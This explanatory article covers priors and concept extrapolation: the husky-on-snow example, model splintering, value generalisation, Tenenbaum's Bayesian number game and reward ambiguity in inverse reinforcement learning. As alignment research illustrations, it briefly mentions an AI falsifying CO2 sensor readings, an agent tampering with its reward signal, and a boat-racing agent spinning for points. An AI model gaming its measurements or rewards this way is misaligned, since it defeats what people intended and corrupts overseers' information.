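# Priors over what concepts mean, and how AI systems extend concepts to new cases

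## What it means to extend a concept, and where a prior comes in

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to cases unlike the ones in which someone learned it. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing, and AI systems have to do it too. This is hard because a limited set of examples of "husky" or "harm" will usually fit many different rules, and those rules give different answers in new kinds of cases. Which rule the system follows depends on how much weight each rule had before the system saw any examples. Statisticians call this weighting a prior.

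Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, illustrates the difficulty with a small example. Some people want a program to sort photographs of dogs by breed. They have one set of photographs labelled by breed and a second set without labels. Every husky in the first set stands on snow, but some huskies in the second set stand on grass. One rule that labels every photograph in the first set correctly is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks a good deal like a wolf. Another is that a photograph shows a husky if much of its lower half is white. Only the first rule also correctly labels a husky on grass.

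Each of these rules is a candidate meaning of "husky", a complete rule for what counts as a husky and what doesn't (technical papers say "hypothesis"). The prior is the weight on each candidate meaning before the examples, and the posterior is the weight on each one afterwards. Examples take weight away from meanings that fit them badly, so the first few photographs would rule out "small, short-haired dog". But "wolf-like dog" and "white lower half" fit the marked photographs equally well, so the photographs don't shift weight between them, and whichever had more weight at the start still has more at the end. Another thousand photographs of huskies on snow wouldn't change that balance, but one labelled photograph of a husky on grass would. A husky on grass lies outside the training distribution, which is the range of scenes the marked photographs came from and how often each kind of scene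 appeared.

People who look at the marked photographs rarely think the marks refer to snow, even if they have never heard of huskies. Barnes supposes labellers who know dogs in general and what a breed is, but could not name this one. They would still favour the wolf-like dog, because they have a prior expectation that a breed name refers to the animal in the picture and not to the ground under it.

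A neural network has an inductive bias rather than an explicit list of meanings with weights. This bias is whatever in its architecture, training procedure or earlier data makes it end up with one rule rather than another that fits equally well. Nobody sets the network's prior directly, because a large modern model starts out unorganised and acquires its structure during training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) contrasts this with classical statistics, where models were small and had whatever structure their makers gave them. Barnes thinks the bias probably gives the dog no advantage over the white pixels, but she was imagining a network and did not train one to check. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer, gives much the same example, with wolves on snow and foxes on grass. The classifier learns to separate white from green, since that is the simplest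 difference between the two sets of pictures.

Good image models may no longer fail this way. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong 2026) grants that a well-trained model could probably pass a version of the test with wolves and huskies, because it would already have seen enough wolves and dogs. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was one of the primer's four authors, does not count this as a solution, because the extra photographs move the hard cases inside the training distribution and the model still has no way of coping with cases outside it. This limitation hardly matters for dogs, since photographs of them are easy to collect, but it does matter for concepts whose difficult cases do not exist yet.

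### When the features of a concept come apart

Death is the primer's main example of such a concept. People once defined death as the heart stopping. This worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together, and the heart was the easiest to check. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient out of bed the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Medicine adopted brain death as its general definition, and Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to change again if anyone learns to rebuild a brain.

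Armstrong calls what happened to "death" model splintering, in which the features that defined a concept break down because the world, or somebody's model of it, has changed. The response is concept extrapolation, which the primer defines as carrying the concept into the new environment while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a value, preference, goal or reward, this is called value extrapolation. For example, suppose an AI's task is to lower the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. The readings are a good proxy for the amount of gas until the AI finds that it can falsify them. After that, "low readings" and "little carbon dioxide" are different goals, and somebody or something has to extend the original goal to the new situation.

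These definitions rest on a broad claim that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features, and so can splinter when the correlations fail. Franklin and colleagues mostly assert this rather than argue for it. Gold looks like a counterexample, since atomic number settles what is gold. But for thousands of years before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, people used the word for a yellow, heavy, soft metal, so the concept was then a bundle of features like the others. The claim seems safe enough for the concepts that matter here, such as death, harm or happiness.

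The primer also treats splintering as a kind of out-of-distribution behaviour, in which a learning system fails on data unlike its training data. That is true, but it covers two different situations. When a classifier fails to recognise a husky on grass, only its substitute for the concept has failed. People's concept of a husky still works, and any dog breeder could give the right answer. When surgeons began to restart hearts, people's own concept of death failed, so no expert already knew the right answer.

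In both situations, the definition of concept extrapolation requires preserving as much of the old meaning as possible but does not specify which features carried that meaning. The old cases cannot settle this, because the features always occurred together in them. The doctors who went from defining death by the heart to defining it by the brain already thought that death matters because a person ends, not because a pulse stops. Their prior gave more weight to one candidate meaning than to another that fitted every past death equally well.

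### From a repainted car to a new physics

In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong puts changes of this kind on a continuum from small to large. Painting a car a new colour is a small change. It is still a car, and there is only one sensible way to extend the concept. Changes of ontology, in which the basic things in a theory are replaced by others, are at the far end, and there it may be quite unclear what to do. *Broadening the training set for alignment* similarly argues that "out of distribution" is too coarse as a yes-or-no label, because how well a system generalises depends on how far outside the distribution the new case lies and in what respects.

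The clearest large-scale examples come from physics. *“Generalised” models*, a set of lecture slides by Armstrong, lists a series of theories. Aristotle's physics had elements, natural motions and celestial spheres. Newton's had force, mass and acceleration, relativity has curved space-time, and quantum mechanics has operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. If a goal mentioned celestial spheres, that term would refer to nothing in Newton's physics.

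The concept of mass survived better. Newtonian mass made sense only in a Newtonian universe, and physicists undermined it when they found that the speed of light is the same however the observer moves. Relativity still has concepts of mass and energy, though, and Armstrong sees a definite continuity between them and the old ones. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks whether physicists could have extended the old concepts in many different ways, Armstrong says not really. He later allows that this may be hindsight, and that physicists may have discarded other candidates along the way. The history of mass supports this. Many older textbooks used a "relativistic mass" that grows with speed, while most physicists now use "mass" to mean rest mass, which doesn't change with speed. Both closely match Newton's mass for slow objects.

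The everyday concept of temperature, found in remarks like "it feels hot today", developed into two concepts that are both still in use. One is the physicist's quantity, the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy. The other is the felt warmth that neuroscientists study. A machine told to keep people at a comfortable temperature would need to determine which concept the instruction refers to.

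Armstrong has tried to describe the whole continuum in a single formalism. He defines a world-model as a set of features together with a probability for each combination of their values. For example, one model of a gas has pressure, volume and temperature as features, and the ideal gas laws determine which combinations are likely. A second model describes the same gas as moving atoms. To compare the two, we translate the features of one into the features of the other and check whether the probabilities agree. If they agree exactly, the new model is a pure refinement and every old concept carries over. Usually they agree only roughly, which means that the old model contained errors as well as gaps, and a concept that relied on the errors has to change. Armstrong told AXRP that the formalism may be too general, since it is easy to build toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others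 in which it fails. He thinks the difficulty of real cases has to be determined by experiment.

### Concepts that may be dropped and concepts that may not

His August 2026 posts, which use the term "value generalisation" instead of "value extrapolation", apply the same picture to goals. An agent models its environment with features, which are the objects it uses to describe situations and to plan. The features depend on what the agent is doing. A doctor out for a walk may divide rocks into pretty and boring, or into those in the way and those not, while a geologist distinguishes dozens of kinds.

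Goals are defined over these features. "Make money", "save lives" and "increase human happiness" refer to money, lives and happiness as the agent's model represents them, not to the underlying physical reality. A goal can therefore stop having a definite meaning when the agent moves to a new model, even if nobody has changed the goal. Discovering a new option, such as altering the signal that reports its own reward, can be enough to cause this. Value generalisation is the ability to extend the goal to the new features so that it still matches what people wanted.

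Armstrong contrasts this with empirical generalisation, by which he means updating features so that the agent keeps or improves its power to predict and influence the world. The agent may drop an empirical concept that no longer helps it do this. Scientists refined the concept of heat because it remained useful, but gave up vitalism, the doctrine that living things run on a special life force, because it did not. An agent might one day predict the world perfectly well without the concept of suffering, perhaps by tracking atoms. But if it dropped the concept, the instruction "avoid human suffering" would have no content, so something in the new model has to take over the concept's role.

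He concludes that value generalisation is strictly harder than empirical generalisation, and he adds a second reason. An agent with unlimited computing power and observation could work out everything empirical, but extending a value also involves moral choices that observation alone does not settle. For example, a program that plays a boat-racing game may find, correctly, that spinning in circles forever earns the most points, but it needs more than this empirical finding to recognise that the points were not meant to reward spinning.

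His slides give a human example, a Croatian in the 1980s who is a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. He could hold all these loyalties without ranking them. After Croatia declared independence in 1991, they came into conflict, and he could not have worked out which one he had cared about most by learning more about the Balkans.

People do sometimes give up a value, which makes the contrast less sharp. The same slides begin a short list on the morality of past, present and future with "honour is vital", and many societies that once killed for honour now care little about it. Armstrong needs only a narrower point, which still holds. Those societies gave up honour because their members came to care about other things, but an agent that dropped "suffering" because the concept had stopped helping its predictions would have no such reason.

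Coining a new word doesn't solve the problem for an agent either. *Reward splintering for AI design*, another of Armstrong's pieces, considers whether a simple algorithm could be happy, and whether a person who cannot form new memories could. We could widen "happiness" to include an unusual case or give that case its own name. Armstrong would include the person and put the algorithm in a separate category, with a label like "simple algorithmic happiness". Either choice works as a description, but for an agent tasked with promoting happiness, the choice determines whether it should work on producing billions of simple algorithms.

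Because of this difference, a prior matters more for values than for empirical concepts. A poor prior over empirical concepts slows learning, but an agent can recover if it keeps testing its predictions against the world. With values, the corrections have to come from people, who may not have encountered the new case themselves. If they supply none, the agent acts on the prior it began with.

### Where the question came from

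Psychologists were asking a version of this question about people long before anyone asked it about the goals of machines. In 2007 Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum published a study of word learning as Bayesian inference, which Smith (2021) presents in the lecture course *Simulating Language*. They showed people a few objects, told them "these are feps", and asked them to pick out all the other feps. "Fep" is an invented word, so participants could rely only on the examples and their own expectations. Xu and Tenenbaum's model starts with a prior over candidate meanings, updates it on the examples and computes the probability that each new object is a fep. They compared its output with adults' choices. One of their priors favoured categories that stand out clearly from their neighbours.

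AI safety researchers came to this problem through value learning, the attempt to have machines learn what people want instead of having programmers write it down. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which builds on work from 2015 onwards, asks how to create agents that behave as the user intends. It proposes training a reward model on the user's feedback to learn which behaviour is good, then training an agent on the rewards this model assigns. The user can only give feedback on behaviour that has occurred, so the reward model has to extrapolate to everything else. "What the user wants", like "husky", then has to be extended from observed cases to new ones.

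Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a wrong prior, which makes networks need a lot of data and generalise in ways that people would not endorse. He thought this was a particular problem for safety, not just a handicap shared equally by every AI, because the mismatch may be worse for some questions than for others. An agent with simple goals may never need to answer the questions where it is worse, while an agent that serves human interests will. He also feared that a network might arrive at a better prior by containing a reasoner with its own goals. He thought it unclear how serious either danger is in practice.

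Barnes used the husky example to explain Christiano's proposed remedy, which was to take human judgements of plausibility as the prior. Her real concern was a model that knows more about the world than its overseers, who can train it only on questions they can answer themselves. On all of those questions, "the true answer" and "the answer a person would give" may coincide, but the overseers most need the model's help on questions where the two differ.

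## How a prior and a few examples produce an extrapolation

Tenenbaum (1999), in *A Bayesian framework for concept learning*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, used rules about the whole numbers from 1 to 100 to study how people judge new cases from a few examples. With such rules, a researcher can at least try to list every candidate and assign each a probability, which nobody can do for the meanings of "husky" or "happiness". In his number game, a short computer program accepts numbers that fit a simple rule, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45", and rejects the rest. The player sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept.

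If 16 is the only example of a concept, it gives little evidence about which other numbers belong. The number 17 is close to it, 32 is also a power of two, and 6 shares a digit with it. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, most people think of powers of two and are confident that 32 belongs. But "even numbers" and "powers of two except 32" also fit all four examples, and logic alone doesn't favour any of the three rules. Tenenbaum attributes people's confidence about 32 to the weights they gave the rules beforehand, combined with an assumption about how somebody chose the examples.

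### From a list of meanings to a prediction

The model treats each candidate meaning, h, as a set of numbers, and |h| is how many numbers the set contains. For the even numbers up to 100, |h| is 50. Tenenbaum's short paper on the game, *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, uses 5,083 candidate meanings. A few dozen are mathematical: odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers with the same last digit. The rest are intervals, such as 20 to 30, one for every possible pair of endpoints.

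This list is the prior's support, the set of meanings that have any weight at all. It is tiny compared with the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different sets that 100 numbers can form, and the model has to leave nearly all of them out. Suppose it gave every set equal weight instead. For each set that contained the four examples and 32, there would be another set that was identical except for lacking 32, and that set would fit the examples at least as well. The learner could then never give 32, or any other number it had not seen, more than a 50% chance of belonging to the concept.

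Each meaning on the list has a prior weight, p(h), and the weights add up to 1. Tenenbaum did not choose 5,083 weights one by one. He gave half of the total to the mathematical meanings, in equal shares, and half to the intervals, by the formula

p(h) ∝ (|h| / σ²) · e^(−|h|/σ)

with σ set to 10, so that an interval of about ten numbers gets more weight than a very short or very long one. There are about 150 times as many intervals as mathematical rules, so any single rule starts with about 150 times the weight of an average interval.

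A learner's knowledge of the subject also enters through the prior. *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006), a textbook-style summary of the thesis, gives the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 as examples. If they come from an arithmetic rule, 400 probably belongs with them and 1183 probably doesn't. The reverse is true if they are healthy cholesterol levels.

The likelihood, p(X | h), is how probable the examples X would be if h were the true meaning. Tenenbaum assumes that somebody draws each example at random from the numbers that fall under the concept. Every member of h then has a chance of 1/|h| of coming up on each draw, so for n independent draws

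p(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ if h contains every example, and 0 otherwise.

Tenenbaum calls the consequence of this formula the size principle. Among the meanings that fit the examples, smaller ones have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. If the program accepted all 50 even numbers, it would be a suspicious coincidence for four random draws to all be powers of two. The probability of drawing 16, 8, 2 and 64 in that order is 1/50⁴ under "even numbers" and 1/6⁴ under "powers of two", which has six members if we leave out 1. The second probability is about 4,800 times the first. After one example, it would have been only about eight times as large.

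Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior:

p(h | X) = p(X | h) · p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) · p(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the meanings on the list and makes the new weights add up to 1.

To predict whether a new number y belongs to the concept C, the model averages over meanings instead of choosing one:

p(y ∈ C | X) = Σ p(y ∈ C | h) · p(h | X)

Here p(y ∈ C | h) is 1 if h contains y and 0 if it doesn't, so the probability that y belongs to C is the total posterior weight of the meanings that contain y.

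Gureckis Lab's interactive *Bayesian Number Game* shows what this averaging does when 16 is the only example. "Powers of 4" has a posterior weight of 0.33, "powers of 2" has 0.16, "squares" and "ending in 6" have 0.10 each, "multiples of 8" has 0.08, "multiples of 4" has 0.04 and "even numbers" has 0.02. No single rule has half the weight, but the number 4 fits five of these seven rules, so its probability of belonging is 0.67. The number 3 fits none of them, only some of the intervals, and its probability is 0.01.

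As examples accumulate, the posterior usually concentrates on fewer meanings and the predictions become sharper. After one example, both people's judgments and the model's predictions look based on similarity, while after four they look based on a rule. Psychologists had often explained these two patterns as separate mental processes. In Tenenbaum's model, one calculation produces both, and which one appears depends on how widely the posterior is spread across possible meanings.

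### The same four numbers under two priors

Three meanings are enough to show how much the prior matters. The table applies the formulas to the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 under two priors. Prior A gives "powers of two except 32" almost no weight, while prior B gives it as much weight as "powers of two".

| Candidate meaning | Members | Likelihood | Prior A | Posterior A | Prior B | Posterior B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
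| Even numbers | 50 | 0.00000016 | 0.6 | 0.0003 | 0.6 | 0.0002 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 0.00077 | 0.399 | 0.9945 | 0.2 | 0.3253 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 0.0016 | 0.001 | 0.0052 | 0.2 | 0.6745 |
| **Probability that 32 belongs** | | | | **0.995** | | **0.33** |

For prior A, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.000000096, 0.000308 and 0.0000016. They add up to about 0.00031, and dividing each product by that sum gives the posterior. The number 32 fits the first two meanings but not the third, so the probability that it belongs is 0.0003 plus 0.9945, or about 0.995. The same steps with prior B give 0.33. Both learners reasoned correctly from the same four numbers, yet one is almost certain that 32 belongs and the other thinks it probably doesn't.

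The examples nearly rule out "even numbers", which had the most weight under both priors, because the size principle counts so heavily against it. But they barely distinguish between the two remaining rules, and they slightly favour the wrong one. As Murphy points out, "powers of two except 32" has the highest likelihood of all, since it excludes a number that didn't come up. Four examples favour it over "powers of two" by a factor of (6/5)⁴, or about 2. Under prior A, the odds against it fall only from 399:1 to about 192:1. Under prior B, the odds were even, so a factor of 2 puts it ahead.

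More examples would eventually correct prior B. If 32 ever came up, the probability of "powers of two except 32" would drop to zero at once. As long as 32 didn't come up, each further draw would multiply the odds in favour of the exception by 6/5, and a learner with prior A would need 33 draws in all, none of them 32, to reach even odds. This seems reasonable, because 33 random draws from all six numbers would miss 32 only about once in 400 tries.

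Prior B does not violate Bayes' rule. Murphy calls the exception for 32 "conceptually unnatural", which is a judgement about how people think rather than a mathematical result. He adds that a child and a mathematics professor would have different priors and so reach different answers, and that this subjectivity makes the approach controversial. The child might give some advanced concepts no weight at all. No number of examples can raise a zero weight, as they could a small one, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

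### When the examples are not random draws

The factor 1/|h| is correct only if the examples were drawn at random from the concept itself, which psychologists call strong sampling. In what they call weak sampling, a person might pick numbers at random from 1 to 100 and then check whether the program accepts them. Picking four powers of two in a row would be equally unlikely whichever rule the program follows, so every meaning that fits the results has the same likelihood, whatever its size.

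Tenenbaum's *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* points out that under weak sampling the prior alone determines how far a learner generalises among the meanings that fit. In the three-rule example, all the rules fit all four numbers, so the posterior equals the prior. With prior A, the probability that 88 belongs is 0.6, compared with 0.0003 under strong sampling. More powers of two would leave that probability unchanged. The learner would have to wait for an even number that isn't a power of two and see whether the program accepted it.

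If somebody took the photographs of huskies on snow first and labelled them afterwards, they are closer to weak sampling, and adding more of them changes nothing. But if the learner wrongly treats them as random draws from all huskies, each picture adds support for a narrower meaning, "wolf-like dog on snow". If half of all huskies stood on snow, ten snowy photographs would favour the narrow meaning by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, even though they were all on snow only because the photographer worked in winter.

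In an example from *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019), a learner hears that dogs and wolves produce a substance called leptine and considers six groups of animals that might produce it, all equally likely beforehand. Three of the groups contain both dogs and wolves: canines (36 species), placental mammals (4,000) and all mammals (5,000). Under weak sampling, each of the three ends up with a probability of 1/3. Under strong sampling, canines become almost 20,000 times as probable as all mammals. If the learner had heard about dogs and koalas instead, only "all mammals" would fit, and the sampling assumption would make no difference.

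They then tested whether people reason this way. They told 184 people that three kinds of living thing shared a property, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how likely it was that all of a larger category had it. Half read that somebody had deliberately chosen the three to show the variety of things with the property. The other half read that a student had opened a book at random pages. The second group generalised more widely, with an average rating of 5.23 against 4.33. As the model predicts, the instructions made the most difference when the three examples were similar, such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. But about 30 per cent of the first group made little or no distinction between similar and varied examples.

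The first group's instructions did not really describe random drawing. If someone who wants to show variety can offer only rabbits, raccoons and squirrels, the reader has even more reason to think that the property extends no further. So the experiment is good evidence that people consider where examples come from, but it doesn't test the exact factor 1/|h|. Xu and Tenenbaum found something similar with invented words. According to *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, learners given identical examples tended to generalise differently depending on whether the source knew the word. Researchers now often model a teacher's choices separately from random draws, as in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, because a teacher picks examples with the learner's likely beliefs in mind.

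### How well the model predicts people

Tenenbaum's original test of the number game had only eight participants. They saw either one example or four, and rated the probability that each of 30 other numbers belonged to the same concept. With 16 alone, most numbers received fairly similar ratings, though 8 was rated a little higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. With 16, 8, 2 and 64, powers of two were rated close to 1 and other numbers close to 0. With 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, the ratings fell gradually, dropping below one half about two or three numbers beyond the examples.

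The model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in these ratings. Tenenbaum also tested versions with parts removed. The version without the size principle accounted for 74 per cent, because it did not become more selective after four examples. A version that kept the size principle but always chose the smallest fitting meaning, with no averaging, accounted for 47 per cent and was far too cautious when 16 was the only example. The full model fits well partly because Tenenbaum based his list on groupings that earlier researchers had found in people's judgements of similarity between digits, and because he treated the split between rules and intervals as an adjustable parameter. The comparison between versions is more informative, because they all use the same list and so their differences show what each part contributes.

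He had already tried the approach on a continuous problem. Six people each completed 216 trials in which they saw dots on a screen, supposedly the insulin and cholesterol levels of healthy patients, and drew the rectangle they thought marked the full healthy range. Here the average over meanings has a simple form. Suppose the learner has no expectation about where the rectangle lies or how large it is, and n examples span a range r in one direction. The probability that a point at distance d beyond that range belongs is

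1 / (1 + d/r)ⁿ⁻¹

A learner who draws the edge where this probability falls to one half will place it r past the outermost example after two examples, 0.41r after three and 0.014r after fifty. People broadly followed this pattern, drawing rectangles that extended further beyond the dots when the dots were more spread out and less far when there were more of them. A model with weak sampling predicted the same margin on every trial, and one based on the smallest rectangle containing the dots predicted no margin.

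The prior mattered in this experiment too. A learner with no expectation about size would extend its rectangles in strict proportion to r, but people who saw only a few dots did not. They seem to have assumed that a rectangle's size had to suit the window on the screen. Tenenbaum's model fitted their average behaviour very well when he gave it a prior with a typical rectangle size of 5 units in a window 24 units wide.

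A later experiment used photographs and made-up words. People who saw one toy animal labelled "blicket" were unsure how broadly the word applied, but after seeing three dalmatians with that label, most of them restricted it to dalmatians. The model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in their choices. It needed a built-in preference for middle-level categories such as "dog", and its list of categories came from the participants' judgements of similarity.

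*A large dataset of generalization patterns in the number game* (Bigelow and Piantadosi, 2016) allowed a much broader test. It covers 255 sets of one to four examples, with yes-or-no answers from at least nine people for each number from 1 to 100. The answers show the same mixture of rules and closeness that Tenenbaum found.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, fitted the model to these answers and measured the mismatch on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1. With half of the prior weight on rules, the mismatch was 0.36. It fell to 0.30 with nine-tenths of the weight on rules and an allowance for random responses 15 per cent of the time. Picking the single most probable meaning instead of averaging raised it to 0.60, and choosing by likelihood alone, with no prior, raised it to 0.66. But removing the size principle gave a mismatch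 of 0.33, slightly better than the standard model's 0.36 before fitting.

For these data, the prior and the averaging mattered much more than the size principle. The result doesn't show that people ignore size, because Bazigaran and Sohn did not adjust the reduced versions in the same way as the full model. Some of the sets also contain only one number, so the size principle has little effect on them. Still, the result supports the size principle less strongly than the data from Tenenbaum's eight participants did.

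*Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) looked for the size principle in similarity judgements. People are more willing to extend a property from a zebra to a lion if the two share many features, so similarity can be used as a proxy for generalisation. Each feature, such as "has wings", picks out a set of objects and can be treated as a candidate meaning. Peterson and Griffiths estimated the weight of each shared feature in people's similarity ratings. If all the features have similar priors, the size principle predicts that this weight is proportional to 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of objects with the feature. A plot of weight against size on logarithmic scales should then be a straight line with a slope of −1.

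Peterson and Griffiths found the expected negative correlation between a feature's size and its weight in almost every set they tested. The average was −0.43 in 15 categories of words from a Belgian database, including birds, tools and professions, −0.63 in 17 older sets of word ratings, and about −0.42 in five sets of photographs, with features from a neural network. The figure for the older sets is less impressive than it looks because several of them had only a handful of usable features. The set for fish had two, which guarantees a correlation of 1 or −1. The slopes also varied widely, even between nearly identical sets of fruit, and Peterson and Griffiths could not explain why. The evidence supports a general tendency for narrower features to get more weight, but not the exact formula.

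It also leaves open why the tendency exists. Navarro and Perfors showed in 2010 that it can arise without random sampling. If a learner looks for features whose members all resemble one another, small groups will tend to get more weight because of how similarities vary within groups of different sizes. People might therefore follow something like the size principle without assuming anything about how the examples were chosen.

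### What the model leaves out

The average can be computed exactly only because the list of meanings is short. A computer can easily add up 5,083 terms, but Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, note that the full sum is generally impossible to compute for richer sets of meanings. Tenenbaum offered the model as a description of the problem the mind solves, without claiming that people carry out the sum, and suggested that the brain might approximate the answer with separate processes for similarity and for rules.

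The fixed list is a more serious simplification. Tenenbaum's list does not include "a power of two plus one", one of the rules behind Bigelow and Piantadosi's examples, which gives 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and 65. If the examples were 3, 9, 33 and 65, the only meanings on the list that fit would be "odd numbers" and some very wide intervals, and the model would give 7 at least as high a probability as 17. A person might notice the pattern and form a new hypothesis. Later models can also build new meanings. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), for instance, a language model proposes them as sentences.

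Even when the right rule is on the list, people don't always find it. Lake and colleagues report that, given 66 and 78, the model puts a little over half of its weight on "multiples of 6". Most people miss this rule and answer more as if the rule were "even numbers". Given 8, 80 and 48, the model puts 89 per cent of its weight on "multiples of 8", while people also accept other even numbers, numbers ending in 8 and all numbers in the eighties. On 51 sets of examples that Lake and colleagues set aside for testing, the model's predictions correlated at 0.66 with people's answers, compared with 0.81 for a hybrid that added a neural network trained on human answers.

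Improving the prior over the same list of meanings was not enough to close this gap. When Lake and colleagues adjusted the prior weight of every meaning to fit people's answers on other sets, the correlation rose only to 0.67. It reached 0.78 when they also let some members of a meaning be more likely examples than others. This suggests that the model's main fault here was treating each concept as a sharply bounded set whose members are all equally good examples, rather than the weights it used.

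## What examples cannot settle, and what a poor prior then costs

In the number game, a learner with a bad prior could eventually recover, because the rival rules gave the examples different probabilities. Outside the game, every available example is often just as probable under one candidate meaning as under another. Such meanings are observationally equivalent, so a learner's preference between them depends entirely on its prior.

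### Why the odds stay where they were

The result follows from Bayes' rule in a line. Dividing the posterior of one meaning by the posterior of another removes the sum in the denominator and leaves

p(h₁ | X) / p(h₂ | X) = [p(X | h₁) / p(X | h₂)] · [p(h₁) / p(h₂)]

The posterior odds between two possible meanings of a concept are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. If both meanings give each example the same probability, that ratio is 1 however many examples there are, so the odds stay where the prior set them.

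Suppose a learner considers two rules for "husky", the wolf-like dog ("dog") and the white lower half of the picture ("snow"), and starts with odds of 1 to 99 against "dog". Suppose also that the person labelling the photographs gets 2 per cent of the labels wrong at random. When a picture shows a husky on snow, both rules give the label "husky" a probability of 0.98. Ten million such pictures leave the weight on "dog" at 0.01, where it began. (This takes the photographs as given and asks only how well each rule predicts the labels, as in weak sampling.)

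By contrast, a labelled husky on grass favours "dog". The label has a probability of 0.98 under "dog" and 0.02 under "snow", where it would have to be a mistake. The ratio is 49, so the odds of "dog" to "snow" become 49 to 99, and the weight on "dog" rises to about 0.33. A second such photograph makes the odds 2,401 to 99 and raises the weight to about 0.96. This assumes that labelling mistakes are independent. If the labeller believed that every grey dog was a husky, the second photograph would add much less.

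Large data sets can still help, because they may contain a few cases where the meanings give different answers. If one photograph in 100,000 showed a husky on grass, the learner would need about 200,000 photographs on average to see two. Someone who knew which two meanings to tell apart could take two such photographs themselves.

Usually nobody has a full list of the competing rules. On AXRP, Armstrong described a set of images in which one handwritten digit sits above another. Images with two zeros are labeled "zero", and images with two ones are labeled "one". People see two possible rules, one about the top digit and one about the bottom, but the upper left curve of either zero would also be enough to sort the images, and so would hundreds of other fragments.

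### A guarantee that depends on feedback

Bayesian learners have a well-known guarantee that seems to make the prior much less important. It uses log loss, which scores a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A learner that averages over meanings gives the whole series of examples the probability

M(X) = Σ p(X | h) · p(h)

None of the terms in this sum is negative, so M(X) is at least as large as the term for the true meaning, h\*. Taking logarithms gives

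log p(X | h\*) − log M(X) ≤ log(1 / p(h\*))

The left side is the learner's excess loss, which is its total loss minus that of a predictor that knew the true meaning from the start. The right side depends only on the prior weight of the true meaning, so the bound doesn't grow with the number of examples. If that weight is 0.01, the bound is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

The table follows the husky learner as it sees photographs of huskies on grass and learns the label of each.

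| Labelled huskies on grass | Odds for "dog" | Weight on "dog" | Total excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 49 : 99 | 0.33 | 5.05 |
| 2 | 2,401 : 99 | 0.96 | 6.59 |
| 3 | 117,649 : 99 | 0.999 | 6.64 |

Most of the loss comes from the first photograph, because the learner gave "husky" only a 3 per cent chance. Photographs after the third add almost no more. Photographs of huskies on snow add no excess loss, since both rules predict their labels equally well.

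The guarantee holds only if the true meaning has some prior weight, because the limit is infinite if p(h\*) is zero. The learner must also average over meanings and see the correct answer after each prediction so that it can update before the next one.

A system in use often isn't told the correct answers. Suppose the learner trains only on photographs taken on snow and then has to sort a thousand unlabelled photographs of huskies on grass. It gives "husky" about a 3 per cent chance every time and loses 5.05 bits on each photograph, about 5,050 in all. The guarantee covers only a learner that updates on every answer, so this result doesn't contradict it. Log loss also doesn't measure harm. A learner with prompt feedback may make only one or two bad mistakes, but even the first could be irreversible.

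### When the examples are people's choices

With values, people often can't supply the equivalent of a husky on grass. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out from someone's behaviour what they want, in the form of a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a family of reward functions that all produce the same behaviour as a given one, r:

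r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Here s is the present situation, a is an action, and p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to situation s′. The discount factor β makes later rewards count for less, and h can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. The formula adds reward for moving towards situations where h is high and subtracts the same amount, adjusted for the delay, for leaving them.

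Suppose someone crosses a bridge every morning to get coffee. One reward function rewards only the coffee. Another also rewards stepping onto the bridge, then penalizes whatever the person does on the far bank by the same amount. The two functions predict the same walk every day because the bonus and penalty cancel. But if the bridge were blocked halfway and everyone had to turn back, an agent with the second function could keep stepping onto it forever, because it would collect the bonus without ever reaching the far bank, where the penalty applies.

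*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that if two reward functions lead to the same distribution of behaviour, no method that uses only that behaviour can distinguish them. Watching people in several environments reduces the ambiguity, according to earlier results surveyed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In the example, watching the person on the morning after the bridge closed would settle the question.

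Asking people to compare things leads to a similar problem. Developers often train reward models by showing people two answers from a language model and recording which they prefer. The standard model assumes that the choice depends only on the difference in reward between the answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds an attention multiplier, β, and a default tendency, η, such as a liking for familiar formats:

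log-odds of a choice = η + β · (difference in reward)

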